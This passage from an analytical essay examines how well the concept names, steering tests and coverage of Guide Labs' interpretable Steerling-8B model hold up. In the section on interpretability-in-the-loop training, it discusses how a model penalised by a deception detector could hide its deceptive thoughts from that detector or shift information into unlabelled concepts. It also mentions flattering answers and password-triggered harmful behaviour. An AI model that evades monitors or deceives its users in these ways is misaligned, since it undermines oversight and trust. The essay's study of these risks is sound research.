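A likely explanation is that true labels restrict each vector to the right passages. If the model uses the "legal text" vector only in passages labelled as legal, the vector should learn to promote words that are common there. But if the model determines when to use the vector, the vector can learn to promote any words that help wherever the unit activates. The language loss does not favour the version that matches the name, so someone who monitored only language performance would not notice the problem.

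Concept names may be more accurate in larger models, but it is unclear by how much. Guide Labs' curve for models like Steerling-8B levels off at a score of 3.92, with a 90% interval from 3.79 to the maximum of 5. Steerling-8B's score peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then fell, so longer training doesn't always improve it.

### Steering towards a named concept

Steering also tests whether a name is accurate. If adding the "legal text" vector makes the model write about law, the name describes at least part of what the vector does.

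Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, steered Steerling-8B towards 100 concepts, using 20 prompts for each. With Mistral as the judge, the average score for how strongly the text expressed the concept rose from 0.015 without steering to 0.783 with it, while the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The near-zero starting score shows that the judge didn't find the concepts in unrelated text.

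In the later steering test by Guide Labs, the average concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.247 out of 2 during mid-training. A score of 1 means the concept is present but weak or indirect, and 2 means it is clearly present. The earlier test used a different set of concepts and prompts, so comparing its result of 0.783 with 1.247 doesn't show how much the model improved.

Before mid-training, roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never activated under steering, so their names did not reliably connect the vector to the unit. Guide Labs reports that after a short test run with steering training, the model activates the target concept in a single step, but it gives no new count of failures.

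Steering training also weakens the higher scores after mid-training as evidence about the names, because it rewarded the model for producing words with high lift. The model could have learned to respond to the vector with the right vocabulary without changing what the unit encodes in ordinary text. During these phases, Guide Labs also switched off the loss that trains units to detect their concepts.

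Steering and top tokens both show what a vector does to the output, but not when the unit normally activates. A "legal text" unit that activated only on commas in contracts could pass both tests if its vector promoted "court" and "judge". The "sports" unit that also encodes gender could also pass, because its vector can still produce text about sport. Checking a name properly requires testing the same unit for what activates it, what it changes and what else it encodes.

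### Naming the discovered concepts

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a simple way to name a discovered concept, which is to list the tokens its vector promotes most and look for a common theme. Guide Labs found concepts for British spelling, numbers written as words, typing errors, broken Unicode characters, and "you" in six languages.

These examples are encouraging because many describe features of language that a list of topics would probably miss. A concept for British spelling could help explain why the model wrote "colour" instead of "color", which a topic like "legal text" could not. The post shows 50 examples and claims thousands of new concepts, out of about 101,000 discovered.

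Guide Labs also compared the quality of labelled and discovered concepts, using a coherence score that combines three measures calculated from the model's internal representations. Labelled concepts mostly scored around 0.35–0.45 and discovered ones around 0.20–0.30. The midpoint of the discovered range is more than a third below that of the labelled range, though Guide Labs describe the difference as modest.

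A language model rated the two groups much more similarly, giving most concepts in both groups 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness and about 5 to 7 for usefulness. Guide Labs take this as a sign that the discovered concepts are not filler. The ratings may be too coarse to show the difference in coherence, and the post reports no human ratings to compare them with.

The post includes a game in which readers match five concept names to lists of tokens. It also shows that random neuron directions from three ordinary models promote tokens with no obvious theme. Neither comparison is very demanding, because five unrelated concepts are easy to tell apart and few researchers would expect a random direction to have a clear meaning. The game would be harder if the wrong answers were closely related, as they were in the human study, and sparse autoencoder features would be a better comparison than random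 directions.

Judging a discovered concept's name by its top tokens is also circular, because someone chose the name to fit those tokens, so a good match is almost guaranteed. The name needs to be tested on evidence that wasn't used to choose it, such as new passages that activate the unit. Labelled concepts don't have this problem because they are named before training, so their top tokens may not match their names.

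Even a good score on such a test would show only that a name predicts when a unit activates, not that the unit is one of the model's natural building blocks. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen features scored almost as well as fully trained ones on a test of this kind.

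## What a high share implies for fully interpretable models

Researchers want interpretable models for more than explaining single words. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the goal as understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Getting from a high concept share to that goal takes an argument with several steps:

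1. Every output passes through the concept layer.
2. Named concepts carry most of what passes through it.
3. The names are accurate.
4. Whatever the named concepts miss is harmless.
5. Therefore, people understand the model.

Guide Labs' public statements differ on how transparent Steerling-8B is. In its February 2026 announcement, the company claimed that the model can trace any token it generates to concepts a human can understand. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay that the company's chief executive revised in March 2026, goes further and calls the model "fully transparent by design". But in its June technical report, the company described the model as a first step and "not a fully transparent model".

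### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

In the technical report, Guide Labs call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | How Guide Labs try to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept variables are part of the computation that produces the output | A concept module between the transformer and the output head |
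| Agreement | A concept's contribution predicts how the output changes when someone edits the concept | Adding up the concepts and using a linear output head |
| Validity | The edits resemble what the model met in training | Keeping concept edits within the usual range of activations; training on masked text |
| Interpretation | Each concept's description matches what its variable encodes | Concept labels and a concept loss |
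| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a minimum share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | Losses that shrink the remainder |

Agreement has an exact form:

|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

Δℓ_y is the change in the logit measured by running the edited model, Δ̂ℓ_y is the change calculated beforehand from the contributions, and ξ is the largest error allowed. If "legal text" contributes 2.0 to the logit for "court", switching it off should lower that logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by 1.9, the model meets the condition only when ξ is at least 0.1.

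A model can meet the conditions of nativeness, agreement and validity and still have concept names that mislead people. For example, Guide Labs' "sports" unit also encodes gender, so it fails only the interpretation condition.

Coverage depends on the minimum share, which Guide Labs call ζ. They don't appear to set a value for Steerling-8B. Its average concept contribution of 87.6% would meet a minimum of 80% but not one of 90%.

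None of the conditions requires the unexplained part to be harmless or anyone to know how the earlier layers work. Guide Labs acknowledge that inherent interpretability doesn't mean total mechanistic transparency and guarantees answers only to specified questions about an output. They also write, "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

### Whether outputs pass through the concept layer

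Ismail and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that forcing predictions through a concept module let them explain any generated token using human-understandable concepts. Steerling-8B's remainder complicates that claim, because the output head receives exactly the same hidden state it would receive without the module.

As a result, editing a concept changes the output only if the program freezes the remainder, *ε*, at its pre-edit value, so nativeness and agreement hold only for such edits.

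Defenders can reply that freezing *ε* is the sensible way to define an edit, since it changes only one component. Dropout also removed parts of *ε* during training, so the model learned under conditions in which the concepts affected the output. This is a reasonable defence of the contributions as measurements, but it supports a narrower claim than the argument makes, which is that people can measure and change how much each concept adds to the output score. The output still doesn't have to go through the concepts.

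### Whether named concepts carry most of the output

The 87.6% figure includes discovered concepts, and Guide Labs don't appear to have published the share for labelled concepts alone, so the evidence so far doesn't establish this step for Steerling-8B.

Adebayo argues that researchers can read discovered concepts directly from the model. If so, they could turn much of the discovered share into a named share. If one person needs ten minutes to name a discovered concept and test the name on new text, all 101,196 would take about 17,000 hours, so ten people working full-time could finish in under a year. That seems affordable for a company that spent about 161,000 GPU-hours on pretraining. It is less certain how many of these concepts have an accurate name.

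### Whether the names are accurate enough

The available tests suggest that many of Steerling-8B's concept names fit reasonably well, but they don't show how many are right. Even a low error rate could matter, because an explanation of one token can list up to 32 labelled concepts. If errors were independent, all 32 names would be right only 19% of the time with 95% accuracy per name, and 72% of the time with 99% accuracy.

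Readers can get a general sense of why the model wrote something even if a few concept names are wrong. If 5% of names were wrong and those concepts contributed as much as the others, a reader would misjudge only about 5% of the labelled contribution. But a single misnamed concept could hide a particular influence that a reader is looking for, such as gender in a hiring decision.

### Whether the rest is harmless

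Even when the remainder is small on average, a few tokens can depend on it completely. Suppose the remainder alone determines one token in 1,000 and adds nothing to the others. The concept share is then 100% for 999 tokens and 0% for one, so the mean is 99.9%. But that one token could be the "not" in "do not take these drugs together", and a random sample of 100 tokens would contain no such token about nine times out of ten.

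Steerling-8B's remainder has an average share of 12.4%, so it can supply the whole score for at most 12.4% of tokens, or about one in eight, and half or more of the score for at most 24.8%. These limits are loose, and Guide Labs could replace them with a measurement by publishing the concept share for the 1% or 0.1% of tokens where it is lowest.

Steerling-8B provides the split for every token, so a program could flag any token with a large remainder. This would catch the "not" in the example. It would work less well when two options are close and a small remainder determines the choice, as with "court" and "judge". To catch those cases, the program would have to compare the leading options instead of looking at one logit.

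A more drastic solution is to delete the remainder whenever the model runs. Guide Labs report that this has a small effect on several benchmarks, although a smaller model trained without a remainder was clearly worse. With the remainder deleted, everything that reaches the output would pass through the concept module, but harmful content could still come through discovered concepts that nobody has named.

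Ordinary benchmarks are also unlikely to reveal rare behaviour, such as a harmful response to one password. Unexplained activity may be concentrated in unusual text, as it was in the scrambled request that Ameisen and colleagues traced.

### What happens before the concept layer

If all of these steps held, and everything in Steerling-8B's last hidden state had an accurate name, people would know which concepts each output was built from, but not how the model's 32 transformer layers computed those concepts.

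For example, a user pastes in a contract and writes, "I hope this clause isn't binding." The model answers that the clause is void, and the concept layer shows "contract law" and "unenforceable terms". The model may have found a legal flaw in the clause, or it may have responded to what the user hoped to hear. Both processes could produce the same concept activations and the same answer, but only the first would make the answer trustworthy.

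Guide Labs partly addresses this problem by using Integrated Gradients to trace outputs back to the words of the prompt. Margeloiu and colleagues applied the same method to pixels, but here the neutral baseline is the mask token, which Steerling-8B has learned to treat as missing information. In the contract example, a high score for "I hope" would be a useful warning. But the method gives each token a single number, so it can't show how the model combined the tokens or whether it followed the logic of the clause.

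Guide Labs also retrieve training passages that resemble the output. They describe this as a measure of similarity and don't claim that those passages caused the output.

Adebayo argues against opaque models using the example of a transformer trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. It could give directions with near-perfect accuracy, but its internal map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads. The example also illustrates why the earlier layers matter, because a concept layer at the end of such a model might correctly show "turn left" or "Broadway" before each direction and give no sign that the map was incoherent.

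His colleagues reply that concept training from the start shapes what the whole network learns. Guide Labs argue that pretraining forms a model's representations, while later training can only restructure them. Early concept training plausibly makes the earlier layers more orderly, but successful steering is only weak evidence that it does. Transformer layers mostly add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a concept vector injected at an early layer can reach the concept module even if the layers in between don't use it.

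Models with the same accuracy can also work differently inside. Guide Labs raise this problem as a reason to distrust explanations fitted after training. To address it, they fix the concept list and the way of calculating contributions before training, so that different training runs share the same interface. But the runs would still have different parameters, and could compute the same labelled concepts in different ways. The discovered concepts could also differ, because they aren't fixed in advance.

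Methods such as circuit tracing are meant to explain these earlier steps, but they leave large error terms of their own. Combining them with a concept layer would probably explain more than either alone, because the traced computation would end in clearly labelled concepts.

### Training a model to look interpretable

A forum post about Guide Labs' announcement raised a different worry, about the loss used in training Steerling-8B to align concept activations with labels. This loss could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

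The worry comes from a wider debate about "interpretability-in-the-loop" training, in which an interpretability tool feeds into the loss or reward. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* uses this term and defends the practice in some circumstances, but accepts that it deserves its bad reputation. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds deceptive thoughts. The model can avoid the penalty by having fewer such thoughts, or by having them in a form that the detector misses. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes about AI, calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

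The forum objection is strong when explanations come from a separate branch of the network. Koh and colleagues' multitask network predicted bird attributes, but those predictions had no effect on its choice of species. Steerling-8B's concepts are different because their contributions are terms in the sum that produces each logit. If a unit learned to match its labels but barely affected the output, the breakdown would show a contribution close to zero. If most of the model's useful information moved into the remainder, the remainder's share would grow. Guide Labs call such a decomposition exact but "practically vacuous", and they added losses to prevent it. The remainder's average share of 12.4% suggests that this hasn't happened on a large scale.

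An explanation can be wrong even when the concept lies on the path to the output. The label loss doesn't stop a unit from carrying extra information, so the unit may affect the output for reasons that its name doesn't describe. A concept's activation also may not match the model's behaviour, which is why Guide Labs' steering training rewarded the model for producing words associated with an injected concept as well as for activating it.

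Steerling-8B's concept loss trains units to recognise what a passage contains. It would reward a "deception" unit for detecting deception in text, and would not reward the model for hiding it. Yudkowsky's concern would apply much more directly if developers penalised the model whenever its "deception" unit was active.

Guide Labs propose something similar for future models, with rewards that depend on which concepts a model uses to make decisions. A model could earn such a reward by moving the same information into discovered concepts or the remainder. Its labelled concepts would then look better but be less informative. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on this kind of training, while describing a common fear that it will be fragile and will break the tools auditors need. One precaution would be to keep some concept detectors out of training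 and use them only for audits.

### Whether human vocabulary can suffice

People also need words for what a model represents before they can name it accurately. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that humans and machines have different concepts, so people will need new words for some machine concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues' best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol surprised experts. They suggest AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that people still haven't identified. Guide Labs mention the same move in their post on discovered concepts, and ask where in AlphaGo's representations the insight came from. So neither side thinks a list of familiar topics is enough.

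People can sometimes learn a machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. This is encouraging, but all four had won world titles. Hewitt and colleagues say that a new concept has to be just beyond what the learner already understands, so most people might not have been able to learn these.

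Familiar names can also hide differences between a model's concepts and human ones. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, such as "sentiment_M" with M for machine, to remind people that what the unit tracks probably differs from what humans mean by sentiment. Steerling-8B's "legal text" concept may also differ from what humans mean by legal text.

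One way to create a new word is to add it to a language model's vocabulary and train only its vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Users can then put the word in ordinary prompts. In tests, one new word controlled the length of responses, and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good response, so that people could study that notion. These results show that the method can work for simple concepts, but not that it could capture the idea behind AlphaGo's move.

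Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words might describe any concept, given a long enough description, but they object that such descriptions are too cumbersome to use, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. This makes the disagreement smaller than their title suggests. Each of Guide Labs' labelled concepts has a name, a one-sentence description and a set of typical words, so these labels can describe some things that have no established name.

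Guide Labs expect the concept vocabulary to grow and hope it will reach millions of concepts. They want future libraries to be hierarchical and adaptable, and to let users add their own concepts. They also find that concept vectors match their names better as compute increases. For models that generate text from left to right, the fitted curve for this match approaches a perfect score of 5, but halving the distance to 5 would take roughly 1,100 times as much compute. The 90% interval for the curve's limit runs from 3.81 to 5.

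A rising match score doesn't show that the vocabulary is sufficient, because the score covers only concepts that already have names. A model could score 5 on all of them and still rely on many unnamed concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines overtake people. Guide Labs' results can't settle whether they are right, since none of its models is close to superhuman at most tasks.

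A larger library would also add many parameters under the present design. Each labelled concept in Steerling-8B uses 4,096 parameters to detect it and another 4,096 for its vector. A million concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly doubling the size of the model. Guide Labs could compress the vectors, as it does for discovered concepts, but that compression lowered the concept contribution in its smaller model.

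Discovered concepts may be a better source of new vocabulary, because Atlas builds its library from tags that a language model wrote for existing text. But naming discovered concepts by the common theme in their top tokens, as Guide Labs do, favours familiar ideas. If people have never thought of a concept, its top tokens might look random to them. Someone would then discard it as noise or give it a familiar name that doesn't quite fit.

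Existing words can probably explain much of a model like Steerling-8B, which learned mostly from text written by people. They are less likely to be enough for a system that discovers things people don't know, which is the kind Amodei most wants to understand.

### What partial coverage allows

An incomplete account can still help people find problems. Suppose a model helps screen job applications, and a concept for gender adds 1.2 to the logit for "reject" and nothing to the logit for "accept". If these are the only two options, the concept multiplies the odds of rejection by e^1.2, or about 3.3. An auditor who sees this has good reason to investigate, even if most of the model remains unexplained.

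Finding no such contribution would be much weaker evidence, because information about gender could still reach the output through a concept with another name, a discovered concept or the remainder. Partial coverage is therefore more useful for finding a fault than for showing that a model has none.

People can also edit a concept without understanding the rest of the model. Nguyen describes adding, removing and combining concepts while Steerling-8B generates text, and argues that conversations often require control over several concepts at once. Adebayo reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs reduced the rate of those outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. This is a substantial improvement, but a 29% rate is still far from safe.

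Removing a concept also has side effects, even though the formula is additive. A concept's vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it makes the tokens it lowered more likely. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic publishing, "ISBN" and "Publisher" became less likely, but unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

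Guide Labs therefore subtract only the positive effects. If *a_v* is the concept's effect on token *v* and *s* is the strength of the edit, the new logit is

ℓ_v − *s* · max(0, *a_v*)

They also push the hidden states away from the concept. The formula works like a filter on words associated with the concept, so the model might still express the same idea in other words. Guide Labs can calculate the filter's immediate effect on each logit exactly. But once the edit changes one word, the model continues from different text, so checking whether the subject is gone still requires reading the output.
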